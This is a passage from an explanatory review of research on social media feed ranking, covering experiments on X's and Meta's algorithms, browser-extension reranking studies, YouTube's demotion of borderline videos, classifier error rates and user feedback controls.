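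The researchers suggest that the algorithm introduces people to conservative activists, whom some of them follow. The Following feed then shows posts from those accounts, so switching to it doesn't undo the change. To check this, they collected data on which accounts 2,387 participants followed. People who had switched to the algorithm were more likely to follow conservative activists, and those who had switched away from it had not significantly changed whom they followed.

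A more direct check compared people's chronological feeds at the end of the experiment. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points (60%) higher for people who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm than for people who had never switched to it. Both groups' chronological feeds showed the newest posts first, so the difference must come from the accounts people followed. There had been no such difference before the experiment.

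This is good evidence that the algorithm changes whom people follow, and so what a chronological feed contains. The evidence that new follows sustain people's opinions is weaker. Only 556 of the people who began with the chronological feed shared their accounts, and the 3.7-point difference in the last row of the table amounts to about ten people. That difference is also smaller than the 7.4-point change in views of Zelensky. Some people who already followed conservatives may have added more, but for others the posts in the algorithmic feed must have been enough to change their views.

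If followed accounts do preserve the effect, leaving a platform should have more influence than changing its feed, because it cuts people off from those accounts too. Gauthier and colleagues point to an experiment in which people who gave up Facebook in 2018 became less polarized. In another, giving it up before the 2020 election reduced support for Trump, but the result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

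The two starting groups may also have differed in ways that affected the results. Users had to choose the chronological feed deliberately, and those who had done so were older and more educated. Reweighting the sample to match these traits did not remove the asymmetry, but the researchers could not measure every trait, such as how much people like to be in control. Many of these users had probably also used the algorithmic feed before switching, since it was the default. If early exposure has lasting effects, some of these users should already have changed. Either those effects had faded, or the 2023 algorithm influenced users differently from earlier ones.

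### Why the Meta and X results differ

The Meta and X experiments disagree less than their headlines suggest. Taking people off the algorithm had no detectable effect on political attitudes on either company's platforms, and neither study found an effect on affective polarization. The most notable result came from turning the algorithm on, which Meta did not test.

The direction of the switch is therefore the best candidate explanation for the difference, because only one direction had an effect on X, where the platform, period and survey questions were the same for both. Length can't explain the difference, since the experiment that found an effect was shorter.

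The choice of outcomes may have contributed. Suppose Democrats average 30 and Republicans 70 on a scale of conservatism, and a feed moves everyone 2 points to the right. The gap between the parties is still 40, so a measure of issue polarization would miss the change. On X, mostly one side moved, which should have widened the gap in opinions a little. But Gauthier and colleagues also asked about current events, on which people's views are probably less fixed than their feelings about the parties.

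Politics was also far more prominent on X, where about half of the posts in participants' algorithmic feeds were political, compared with 13.5% on Facebook and 5.3% on Instagram. The studies defined political content differently, but the gap is too wide for that to fully explain it. An algorithm with more political posts to choose from has more chance to influence opinions. X's algorithm favoured conservative posts in the feeds of both Democrats and Republicans.

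The timing differed as well. Meta's study covered the last weeks of a presidential campaign, when persuasion may be especially hard, and the company's emergency changes were in force for part of it. The X experiment took place in a quieter summer, a year before Elon Musk endorsed Trump. Pisani and colleagues give another reason not to generalise from one period. In their simulation of Italian Twitter, a chronological feed reduced engagement in most months but increased it in about a third.

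To test whether switching on Facebook's algorithm would also shift opinions, researchers would need people who had not been using it. Nyhan and colleagues suggest studying new users, but they would be hard to find in large numbers because Facebook already has 231 million monthly users in the United States.

### Slow effects and effects on other people

The Meta experiments could have missed the effect of ranking even if ranking had caused the entire rise in American affective polarization. Stray and colleagues put that rise at about 0.6 degrees a year on a 100-point scale of warmth. If switching off a person's ranking had stopped the rise at once, the difference after three months would have been 0.15 degrees. In Stray and colleagues' own experiment with new ranking systems, a fall of 1.5 degrees corresponded to a fall of about 0.03 standard deviations in their index. At that rate, 0.15 degrees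 is about 0.003 standard deviations, which is below the 0.019 that Nyhan and colleagues could reliably detect. Their result is strong evidence against a large, quick effect, but only weak evidence against a slow one.

Effects that pass between people are even harder to measure. Participants with chronological feeds saw posts from friends whose own feeds were ranked, and removing reshares from one person's feed did not stop anyone else from resharing. Creators also had no reason to change what they posted, as in platforms' own small tests. Researchers could measure more of the effects between friends by assigning whole groups of friends to the same feed, but that would still not change what creators post.

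Stray and colleagues expect a ranking designed to reduce polarization to work better if a whole platform adopted it. Switching everyone to a chronological feed might not bring a similar improvement over the results for individual users, because spammers and full-time activists would have more reason to post constantly.

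## Experiments that replace the ranking with another

A chronological feed is only one alternative to a platform's usual ranking. To test whether another ranking would do less harm, researchers have to write one and show it to real users. Several teams have done this without the platforms' help by changing the feed inside people's web browsers.

### Whether the order of posts matters

Many of these rankings only reorder posts that the platform has already chosen, so they can only work if people respond to the order. Chan, Saha and colleagues tested this in *The Ranking Effect* (2025) with 585 American Reddit users. Each participant looked at three screenshots of r/popular, the page Reddit shows to visitors who have not logged in. Each screenshot had ten posts, and participants had two minutes to pick one to three they wanted to read more about. The researchers rotated the same ten posts,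 so a post at the top for one person might be ninth for another.

Participants picked the top post on 36% of the screens and the ninth on 22%. After accounting for differences between the posts and the participants, the researchers estimated that moving a post from the top to the lower half of the page cut its odds of selection by about 40%. For a post with a 36% chance of selection at the top, that would mean a 25% chance further down.

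Few participants noticed this influence. Only 5% named a post's position as a reason for their choices, while 94% named its content. Although position changed which posts they picked, participants didn't rate posts placed higher as more relevant, more trustworthy or better made.

The effect is probably larger in a live feed than in the screenshots. Everyone in the study had all ten posts and time to look through them, but someone using an app may leave before reaching the ninth.

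### How a browser extension changes a feed

A browser extension is a small program that can alter web pages as they load, as an ad blocker does. To re-rank a feed, it works like this:

1. The person opens X or Facebook in a browser, and the page requests a batch of posts from the platform.
2. The extension intercepts the batch before it appears and sends the text to the researchers' server.
3. A classifier, which is a model that labels or rates text, scores each post.
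4. The server puts the posts in a new order. It can also remove some or insert others.
5. The extension hands the new list to the page, which displays it as usual.

Replacing the ranking slows the page, so researchers send the control group's feeds through the same process without changing the order. Otherwise, they might mistake the effect of a slow page for the effect of the new ranking.

A browser extension cannot alter the phone apps, where most people use social media. It also cannot control candidate retrieval. On X it might receive 50 of the thousands of posts the platform considered, and reordering those 50 cannot add the others. Researchers can insert posts from a collection of their own, but that collection will be far smaller than the platform's.

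Creators' incentives stay the same too, because too few people get the new ranking to be worth writing for.

### Moving hostile posts down or up on X

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used an extension to rerank posts expressing partisan animosity on X during the 2024 American presidential campaign. Their 2024 preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, describes the method in detail.

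A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working across party lines. A post that expressed at least four counted as hostile. Such posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw before the experiment changed the ranking.

For the first three days of the ten-day experiment, all participants kept their usual feed. The researchers then moved hostile posts far down the feed for one group and compared it with a control group. In a parallel experiment, they added hostile posts that fitted each participant's politics. They took these posts from other participants' feeds because they had no access to all the posts on X. Participants rated how warmly they felt towards the other party from 0 to 100, both in short questions within the feed and in a survey the day after the experiment.

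| Compared with the control group | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| People who completed the study | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, day after | +2.11 degrees | −2.48 degrees |
| Warmth towards the other party, in the feed | +3.24 degrees | −2.56 degrees |
| Anger, in the feed (0 to 100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, in the feed (0 to 100) | −3.68 | +4.38 |

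All the effects on feelings in the table are statistically significant, and they did not differ detectably between Democrats and Republicans. The changes in anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey. Nobody measured how long the change in warmth lasted.

The estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for moving posts down runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice the estimate. This makes it hard to tell how the effect varies with exposure. Removing nine tenths of the hostile posts and adding a quarter more had effects of about the same size, which might mean that adding hostile posts has a larger effect per post than removing them. But the intervals are wide enough that the effect could also be proportional to exposure.

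Participants also knew that the study might alter their feeds, so some could have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Somewhat reassuringly, the preprint reports that about 74% said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, and that others guessed at changes the researchers had not made.

*Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* (2025), from Science Media Centre Spain, includes two researchers' views on how the result compares with Meta's 2020 experiments, which found no effect on polarization. Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, thought the result appeared to contradict them. Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University of Rome suggested that the results are compatible, because changing the political balance of a feed often has little effect, while reducing animosity has a measurable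 one.

Quattrociocchi's reading seems better. Meta's experiments didn't target hostile posts, and only 3.2% of posts in the usual Facebook feed were uncivil, although the two teams used different definitions. Piccardi and colleagues also accepted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, which excluded about a quarter of the people they screened. The effect on a typical X user may therefore be smaller.

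### Five rankings on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested a wider range of rankings on more people for longer. Stray and colleagues held a competition for ranking algorithms that might improve relations between political groups, and expert judges helped choose three. The organisers added two of their own, which used classifiers from Jigsaw, a Google unit that partly funded the study. From September 2024 to February 2025, 9,386 Americans used a browser extension that either altered their Facebook, X and Reddit feeds or, for the control group, left them unchanged.

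| Ranker | Change to the feed | How it chose posts |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Reordered posts and comments | Favoured reasoning, personal stories, compassion, curiosity, respect and shared interests |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Reordered posts and comments | Favoured the same qualities and penalised insults, threats, fearmongering and outrage |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the 20% most political posts | Picked posts that defied expectations, such as a well-known conservative backing a Democrat |
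| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues | Picked posts on such issues that a language model expected both parties to value |
| Add News | Added news, up to 15% of the feed | Matched reports from 95 reliable outlets to the person's interests |

The two reordering rankers differ in a way that a small calculation makes clear. Uprank Bridging sorts posts by B, the average of the six good qualities. The other version uses:

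score = B − ½ × D − ½ × T

D is the average score for divisive rhetoric, such as fearmongering and stereotyping, and T is the average score for toxicity, which covers insults, threats and attacks on people's identity. Suppose a moving personal story that blames immigrants for a crime has B = 0.6, D = 0.6 and T = 0.4, while a calm explanation of crime figures has B = 0.5, D = 0.1 and T = 0.1. Uprank Bridging ranks the story first, but with the penalties the story scores 0.1 and the explanation 0.4, so the explanation ranks first.

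Diverse Approval comes closest to what researchers usually mean by bridging-based ranking, which favours content that people on opposing sides both value. A language model estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how valuable and engaging an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each post. The ranker used the lower of the two ratings and accepted only posts where it was at least 3. It would therefore reject a post rated 5 for one side and 1 for the other, but could accept a post rated 3 for both, even though the two posts have the same average.

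Diverse Approval depended on the model's predictions of what people would value, and the researchers did not systematically check those predictions. X's fact-checking system, Community Notes, applies a similar principle to ratings from real people.

### What the five rankers changed

The researchers surveyed participants when they joined, just before the November election, and just before the January inauguration. The rankers started on different dates between early September and late October, so participants had been using the new feeds for about three to four months by the last survey.

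The researchers had planned to combine the five groups and compare them with the control group. Their polarization index measures how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the other, and how much more comfortable they are having friends from their own party. The index fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The table also shows each ranker separately. Asterisks mark results significant at the 5% level.

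| Ranker | Polarization (standard deviations) | Positive experiences (standard deviations) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five combined | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
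| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other fell by about 1.5 degrees, from an average of about 40. On its own, this change narrowly missed statistical significance at the 5% level, although the change in the full index was significant. Stray and colleagues compare it with the 2.1-degree change in Piccardi and colleagues' study, but that study measured only feelings towards the other party. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, roughly half of the narrowing came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, and by this measure someone who came to dislike both parties equally would count as less polarized.

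The index of experiences is based on people's answers about whether, on each platform, they had recently had a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them badly or seen something they thought was bad for the world. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes produced most of the decline. Both added posts from accounts that people had not chosen to follow, and news can be depressing. Add News reduced polarization but made the feed less pleasant. The ranker that penalised toxic posts also reduced polarization, without clearly making the feed less pleasant.

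The experiment found no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other party, support for political violence or beliefs about the other side's support for it. The estimated effect on well-being was −0.003 standard deviations, precise enough to rule out a change of more than about 0.04 in either direction. Add News was designed to improve people's knowledge of the news but did not.

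### Pooling, dropouts and desktop computers

Combining the rankers gave the researchers more people to compare with the control group, so they could detect a very small effect. All five estimates for polarization are in the same direction, which supports the combined result. But the average is weak evidence about any one ranker. Only two rankers had a significant effect alone, and running five separate tests makes it more likely that some result will be significant by chance. The researchers also could not statistically distinguish the ranker that penalised toxic posts from the version that didn't, so they haven't shown that the penalties were responsible for the effect.

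The combined figures for time may leave out three of the five rankers, including Diverse Approval, which reduced time on X. They match almost exactly the figures that the paper gives for the two Uprank Bridging rankers alone. A simple average of all five would be about −0.29 minutes on Facebook, +0.13 on X and −0.12 on Reddit.

Of the 16,823 people who installed the extension and took the opening survey, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and 3,739 answered the final survey. Early dropouts could not have biased the comparison, because everyone kept their normal ranking for at least the first two weeks. People in the control and treatment groups later completed surveys at similar rates, which suggests that the new rankings did not cause people to leave. But those who stayed may respond to a new feed differently from those who left.

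The study accepted people who said they did at least 30% of their social media use on a computer, and it left their phone apps unchanged. In the two weeks before the rankers started, the median participant with data for X spent only about 13 seconds a day on X in the browser. The experiment may therefore understate the effect of applying the same ranking to a person's whole feed. If the effect were proportional to the share of use that was re-ranked, someone who did half their scrolling on a phone would have shown only half the full effect.

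Most of the effect may also have come from X. Among people who had not used X in the browser before the rankers started, the estimated fall in polarization was 0.015 standard deviations and no longer significant. This sample was smaller, though, so the difference could be due to chance.

### Hiding toxic posts and altering video recommendations

In *Toxic content and user engagement on social media* (2022), Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues had already used an extension to hide posts. According to Stray and colleagues, this field experiment provided causal evidence that toxic content gets more engagement. A count of likes would be weaker evidence, because toxic posts might get more likes by being about popular subjects. The experiment also suggests that a platform that hides toxic posts would lose some engagement.

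Extensions are less useful for studying video, because a text classifier misses much of what a video contains. Liu and colleagues instead changed the recommendations on a simulated platform modelled on YouTube. Their paper, *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), is about filter bubbles, in which people keep getting material that fits their existing views.

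A simulated platform gives researchers control over every recommendation, including the candidates. But people visit it because a study asks them to, and they don't return every evening for months. Liu and colleagues' result is evidence against the idea that a short run of one-sided videos quickly polarizes people, but it is much weaker evidence about years of use. It also concerns the political slant of recommendations, whereas Piccardi and colleagues changed how much hostility people saw.

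### Do small effects matter at the scale of a platform?

Defenders of these rankings argue that a small change is worthwhile if it reaches everybody and costs little to maintain. Stray and colleagues cite a review in which other attempts to reduce polarization shifted feelings by 5.4 degrees on average. But most of those were one-off exercises, which are hard to repeat with millions of people, whereas a platform could apply a new ranking to all its users and leave it running.

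As a rough illustration, suppose the gap in warmth follows a bell curve with a mean of 40 degrees and a standard deviation of 35. About 12.7% of people would then have a gap above 80 degrees. If everyone's gap shrank by 1.5 degrees, that share would fall to 11.8%. On a platform with 100 million users, nearly 900,000 fewer people would have a gap that large.

However, each of those people has moved only 1.5 degrees, perhaps from 81 to 79.5, and may behave no differently. A small effect on many people is important only if the thing measured has important consequences. The experiment found no change in support for violence or in empathy, and political scientists disagree about whether affective polarization weakens people's commitment to democracy.

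Researchers often express these effects in years, which can make them sound more lasting than they are. A fall of 1.5 degrees equals about two and a half years of the upward trend in the United States. If the trend continued, the gap would return to its old level in that time, though it would still be lower than it would have been otherwise.

Multiplying the effect by millions of users also multiplies its uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for the combined effect on polarization runs from about 0.003 to 0.05 standard deviations. Anyone who counts the fall in polarization across a whole platform should also count the fall in positive experiences, which was, if anything, slightly larger.

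The best reason to expect a larger effect from a platform-wide change is that it would also reach creators and friends. Stray and colleagues cite research in which less polarized people went on to share less polarizing material. Journalists and politicians might also write more constructively if the platform ranked such writing higher. But creators could learn to imitate what the classifiers score highly, for example by putting an attack inside a personal story, as they learned to write clickbait. Experiments with an extension can't show which response would be stronger.

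Results from one platform may not hold on another. In *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes*, Beckwith quotes a commentary by Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker: "What is true of Facebook might not be true of TikTok".

### Does less harmful ranking cost engagement?

Platforms have reason to resist a ranking that makes people use them less. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge offers some evidence that a ranking can reduce polarization without reducing use. With the ranker that penalized toxic posts, people spent about half a minute more per day on X and became slightly less polarized. Likes, shares and other actions on X also increased. This makes it less likely that people spent longer only because they could not find what they wanted, as happened with the bug in Bing's search results.

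Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform's existing ranking is not always the best one for its business. In Li and Gao's simulation, a threshold raised predicted engagement per exposure, which is consistent with this conclusion.

The paper's subtitle, *Reducing Polarization on Social Media without Sacrificing Engagement*, matches only the results for X. In the combined figures, time spent fell by about 7% on Facebook and 11% on Reddit, and rose by about 11% on X. Total time across the three fell by 0.19 minutes a day, or 2%, which was not significant at the 5% level. The extension also couldn't record whether time in the phone apps changed.

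Hostile posts seem to attract engagement. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, found that posts about the opposing political side drew especially many comments and reactions, above all angry ones. Piccardi and colleagues, however, found that political posts on X got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones.

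Their preprint reports that moving hostile posts down had no significant effect on engagement, but the study was too small to rule out a drop. With those posts moved down, people liked 4.15% of the posts they saw, compared with 4.96% in the control group, and reshared 0.46%, compared with 0.74%. Both rates went up when the researchers added hostile posts. None of these four differences was significant, but all go in the direction they would if hostile posts increased engagement. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, an article about the later version in *Science*, reports that people with fewer hostile posts spent less time on X and gave fewer likes.

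Time spent and likes are also only proxies for a platform's revenue. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge left advertisements in their usual places and did not measure revenue. A company could measure it directly by running an A/B test of the same rankers, which would also cover its phone app.

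## Tests of user controls, demotion and limits on what may be recommended

A browser extension can reorder the posts a platform sends, but only the platform can keep a post from becoming a candidate. Platforms do this with some posts they are willing to host but not recommend. They also lower the scores of posts that probably break a rule or come close to breaking one, and they offer users buttons and settings for correcting their feeds.

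### Eligibility rules

Meta's *Recommendation Guidelines* (2020) cover content that people may post on Facebook and Instagram but that Meta won't show "in places where we recommend content". A platform can enforce such a rule at retrieval by leaving the marked posts out of the sources that supply posts from accounts a user doesn't follow. People who follow the account that made a marked post can still receive it.

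Some rules apply to whole accounts. Instagram does not recommend accounts that have repeatedly bought likes, or that fact-checkers have recently and repeatedly found posting false information. It also excludes accounts that refer to suicide or self-harm in their name, photo or biography, unless they focus on support, awareness or recovery.

In a late-2025 filing with California's attorney general, TikTok said it makes everything posted by people under 16 ineligible for the For You feed. This limits how many strangers come across children who post, but it does not change what children watch. According to BTW Media, an earlier update from TikTok (2024) on viewing covers subjects such as dieting, extreme fitness and sadness, where an occasional video may be fine but a cluster may do harm. TikTok says it breaks up these clusters.

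Small accounts lose the largest share of their audience when a post becomes ineligible for recommendation. Suppose the person with 800 followers who writes about recovery gets 300 impressions from followers and 1,200 from strangers. If the platform wrongly marks the post as ineligible, it loses 80% of its audience. A celebrity who gets 400,000 impressions from followers and 100,000 from strangers would lose only 20%. The rule therefore has the least effect on people who already have a large following, such as the far-right activist whose posts Amnesty International studied after the Southport murders.

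Outsiders have little evidence of how much these rules reduce exposure. The best-known figure is YouTube's.

### YouTube's 2019 reduction

In January 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer videos that come close to breaking its rules, which it called "borderline", or that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples included miracle cures and claims that the earth is flat. YouTube said the change would affect less than 1% of videos, all of which would stay on the site.

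YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, from later that year, explains the method. Outside evaluators rated videos using public guidelines. Each video received up to nine opinions, and doctors advised on medical claims. YouTube trained models on the evaluators' consensus and used them to check hundreds of thousands of hours of video a day. By mid-October, the time Americans spent watching this material from "non-subscribed recommendations" had fallen by an average of 70% since January.

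That figure covers only viewing that came from such recommendations. Suppose Americans had watched 50 hours of the videos through them in January and another 50 through subscriptions, searches and links. A 70% cut to the first 50 hours leaves 15, so the total would fall from 100 hours to 65, or by 35%. A Washington Post article carried by the South China Morning Post described the 70% as a fall in all viewing of borderline videos. It also noted that YouTube had not released the underlying figures, including how much time people still spent watching the videos.

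The comparison is also between two periods rather than two randomly assigned groups, so a change in the news or in what people uploaded could explain part of the fall. If YouTube counted borderline videos with the same models it used to limit them, both totals would omit any video the models missed.

YouTube had extended the change to every market where it operates by March 2021. The small share of problematic channels in Haroon and colleagues' later audit is consistent with a lasting reduction, but it cannot show that the 2019 changes caused one, because nobody had run the same audit before those changes.

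### Demotion when harm is rare

Demotion leaves a post eligible to appear but lowers its score. A classifier estimates how likely the post is to be harmful, and the platform demotes it if the estimate passes a threshold. Instagram does this in Feed and Stories with posts that it judges likely to break its rules but has not yet confirmed as violations. Waiting for confirmation would let a harmful post spread.

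When harmful posts are rare, most of the posts a classifier flags will be harmless, even if the classifier sounds accurate. Suppose 1 post in 1,000 is harmful, and the classifier catches 90% of harmful posts but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The table shows the results for a million posts, and what might happen if the platform raised the threshold for flagging.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
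|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts flagged | 900 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 |
| Harmful posts missed | 100 | 400 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 9,990 of 999,000 | about 500 of 999,000 |
| Harmless posts flagged for each harmful one | about 11 | about 0.8 |

Raising the threshold avoids flagging about 9,500 harmless posts but misses 300 more harmful ones. Human reviewers could check every flagged post instead, but at the lower threshold a platform with 100 million posts a day would have to review more than a million of them.

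A platform can also scale the penalty with the classifier's confidence. Meta's *Types of Content We Demote*, updated in July 2025, says that the strength of a demotion may vary with the confidence of the prediction and with the poster's past violations. Meta gives no formula. If a post lost a share of its score equal to its chance of being harmful, the average post flagged at the lower threshold would lose about 8%, and one with a 95% chance would lose 95%. Counting past violations helps against repeat offenders, but a violation recorded by mistake and never corrected can lower the ranking of a person's later posts.

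Meta personalises some demotions, making borderline material, such as gory images or speech close to hate speech, less visible to people who prefer not to see it. People drawn to that material may therefore get less protection from it.

### Uneven errors and hidden penalties

An average error rate can hide a much higher one for a minority. Suppose speakers of one dialect write 5% of harmless posts, and a classifier wrongly flags 3% of theirs and 0.9% of everyone else's. The average error rate on harmless posts is then about 1%.

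| | Harmless posts | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers of the dialect | 50,000 | 1,500 |
| Everyone else | 950,000 | 8,550 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 10,050 |

The overall rate is still about 1%, but the dialect's speakers suffer 15% of the errors. This could happen if evaluators mistook jokes between friends for abuse and the model learned from their ratings. YouTube tries to correct evaluators' mistakes by collecting several opinions and calling in experts. That corrects one person's error, but not a misunderstanding most evaluators share. Meta's page on demotion gives no error rates, overall or for particular groups, so nobody can use it to check how large such gaps are.

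People also struggle to contest a penalty they cannot see. If a post gets 300 views instead of 1,500, its author cannot tell whether the platform demoted it or readers lost interest. In his article for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan called silent downranking a major transparency problem. Twitter withheld most of the code for training its safety classifiers because people might use the code to evade the classifiers.

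Authors need a notice about a particular post before they can argue that the classifier got it wrong. Platforms reply that they publish their rules, but a list of categories shows only what a platform might demote. Meta released its list in *Sharing Our Content Distribution Guidelines* (2021). TikTok's 2024 update came with a feature that lets creators check the status of their accounts. X's Under the Hood tool goes further by reporting labels, though only as totals.

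### Whether "not interested" buttons work

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, ran the largest independent test of YouTube's feedback buttons in 2022, with 22,722 volunteers. A browser extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. When someone clicked it, the extension sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or, for the control group, nothing. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* reports how many later recommendations of similar videos each kind of feedback prevented.

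| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

According to *The ‘You’ in YouTube matters very little*, YouTube rejected the criticism and said that Mozilla's method ignored how the controls work. Part of the disagreement is over what users mean when they reject a video. Someone who rejects a video about broken bones may be tired of that channel, of medical stories or only of that video.

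The buttons ranked differently in a test with artificial accounts. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, had each account watch 40 videos on one subject, such as atheism or right-wing politics, and then try one way of removing that subject from its recommendations. "Not interested" worked best, removing an average of 88% of the homepage recommendations on the subject. No method significantly reduced such recommendations in the list beside a playing video.

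The two results, 11% and 88%, probably differ mainly because of what the users did. Liu and colleagues' test accounts rejected a video on the subject whenever the homepage offered one and did nothing else to suggest interest in it. Mozilla's volunteers kept using YouTube as usual and may have gone on watching videos like those they had rejected. The studies also identified unwanted videos differently. Liu and colleagues used lists of channels, while Mozilla used research assistants and a model to judge whether two videos were similar. The 88% figure is closer to what the button can do, while 11% is closer to its effect in ordinary use.

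TikTok's button also works well under controlled conditions. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, trained accounts to show an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting. They then replayed each account's viewing records on new accounts, creating copies with the same history that could be used differently from then on. In a first test, on cooking, each copy went through another 200 videos.

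| What the account did with cooking videos | Cooking videos in its feed |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Watched them, then pressed "Not Interested" | 4.75% |

The last figure did not differ significantly from the share in a feed with no personalisation. The button did significantly better than skipping in ten of the 15 runs on the three subjects.

The researchers then had some accounts start watching their old subject again. It came back significantly in 11 of the 15 runs for accounts that had skipped it, and in five of 15 for accounts that had used the button. The paper's abstract describes this as what happens when accounts stop signalling disinterest, but these accounts had also resumed watching. Someone who takes up cooking again would welcome the return of recipes, but a single lapse could also bring back betting content for someone trying to give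 up betting.

TikTok's behaviour may have changed since these tests. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits after three years and got considerably different results. It also found signs that TikTok may disregard some of the deliberate actions test accounts take, such as likes. If so, audits could underestimate what the buttons do for real users.

### Few people use the controls consistently

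In Liu and colleagues' survey of 300 American adults, 44% did not know that YouTube had a "Not interested" button. Of those who knew, 82.8% had used it against unwanted recommendations, or about 46% of the whole sample. Even if the button removed 88% of unwanted homepage videos for everyone who had used it, the average reduction across the sample would be only about 41%. TikTok's button is easy to miss too, because users have to open the Share menu or hold a finger on the video.

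People who know about feedback buttons still have to use them repeatedly. A participant in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), an interview study, finished one long video and then had to mark related posts "Not interested" several times to offset it. Twelve participants had stopped using a platform or switched to another when its recommendations became repetitive or no longer suited them. According to Engadget, some of Mozilla's volunteers watched videos while logged out so the videos wouldn't affect their recommendations.

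A feedback button can also help people who never press it, because platforms such as X use the responses to predict what others will reject. Meta's *Instagram Reels Chaining AI system* lists the chance that a person would click "Interested" among the predictions used to recommend videos. But these predictions help only with videos that a person is likely to reject. Someone who can't stop watching dieting videos may never press the button, and people who behave similarly may not press it either.

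### Asking for a different feed in words

Several platforms now let people describe what they want to see. This could help someone whose behaviour doesn't reflect what they want, because they can write "no dieting videos" at a calm moment instead of rejecting each one as it appears.

Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) describes a tool that lists the topics the software predicts a person likes. The person can remove topics or type in new ones. Instagram launched the tool for Reels videos in the United States in December 2025, and by June 2026 it covered the main feed and Explore worldwide, in English. Facebook followed with written prompts in October, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Launches Prompt-Based Feed, Reels Customization* (2026).

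On Threads, Meta's text-based app, people can ask to see more or less of something by writing a public post that begins "Dear Algo". The request lasts three days, according to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026). That suits someone avoiding spoilers for a television programme, but a person recovering from an eating disorder would have to repeat the request publicly about 120 times a year.

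X has been slower. Tubefilter's *What would happen if you could talk directly to the recommendation algorithm?* reported Musk's promise that, before the end of 2025, people would be able to adjust their feeds by asking Grok. In June 2026, Nikita Bier, then still at X, was showing a prototype, according to Roboin's *Musk and Bier say X needs to rethink its recommendation algorithm* (2026). X has also introduced timelines that Grok builds around a chosen topic, but they are not free, according to Biswas's *This new X feature lets Grok AI control your feed*.

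Instagram has not said in its announcements how many people use its tool, and Social Media Today wrote that take-up remained to be seen. The best hint comes from *PILOT* (2025), a small study that let people try different controls. Ten volunteers had both buttons on posts and a box for written requests. Nine used the buttons, but only four wrote a request, even though a researcher had put the box in front of them. Most had already got what they wanted by other means. They also found some wishes hard to put into words, such as wanting more variety, and one wanted about 10% of the feed to ignore their instructions. Ten people in a short session can't show how millions would behave.

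### Feeds that other people build

Bluesky, a social network with more than 45 million users, lets people choose custom feeds made by others. *Paper Skygest* (2026), which describes a feed of academic papers, explains that when someone opens a custom feed, Bluesky sends their identifier to a server that the feed's creator has chosen, and the server returns a ranked list of posts. Unlike a browser extension, a custom feed can draw on public posts from across the network.

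In *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026) collected data on 88,302 of these feeds. They used likes to estimate subscriptions, because Bluesky does not reveal who has saved or viewed a feed. Only 49,069 feeds had any likes. Among those, the median had three, and 121 feeds (0.2%) had more than 1,000. The feeds had about 1.3 million likes in total, so at most about 4% of the 33 million accounts in the study had liked one. People can use a feed without liking it, so the share who use one could be higher.

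Most custom feeds are also much simpler than a platform's ranking. Creators usually select posts by keyword, so a feed about recovering from an eating disorder could pick up posts that use the same words to encourage one. Some keep lists of approved authors instead, which works better but takes more effort, and nearly all the work of running feeds is unpaid. Zhou and colleagues interviewed 24 creators and found that they lacked detailed data on how people used their feeds and got little feedback. Some did not fully understand the filters they had written and avoided changing them.

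### Who has to do the work

Critics object that controls make users responsible for problems that the platform's own choices created. Zhou and colleagues add that constant adjustment fits badly with using feeds for entertainment, and that many people cannot say clearly what they want. Instagram's vice president of product, Tessa Lyons, defended the new settings to Fast Company, saying that the company doesn't always get recommendations right and that people's interests change. Search Engine Land quotes her as wanting to "give people control over the experience that they have on Instagram".

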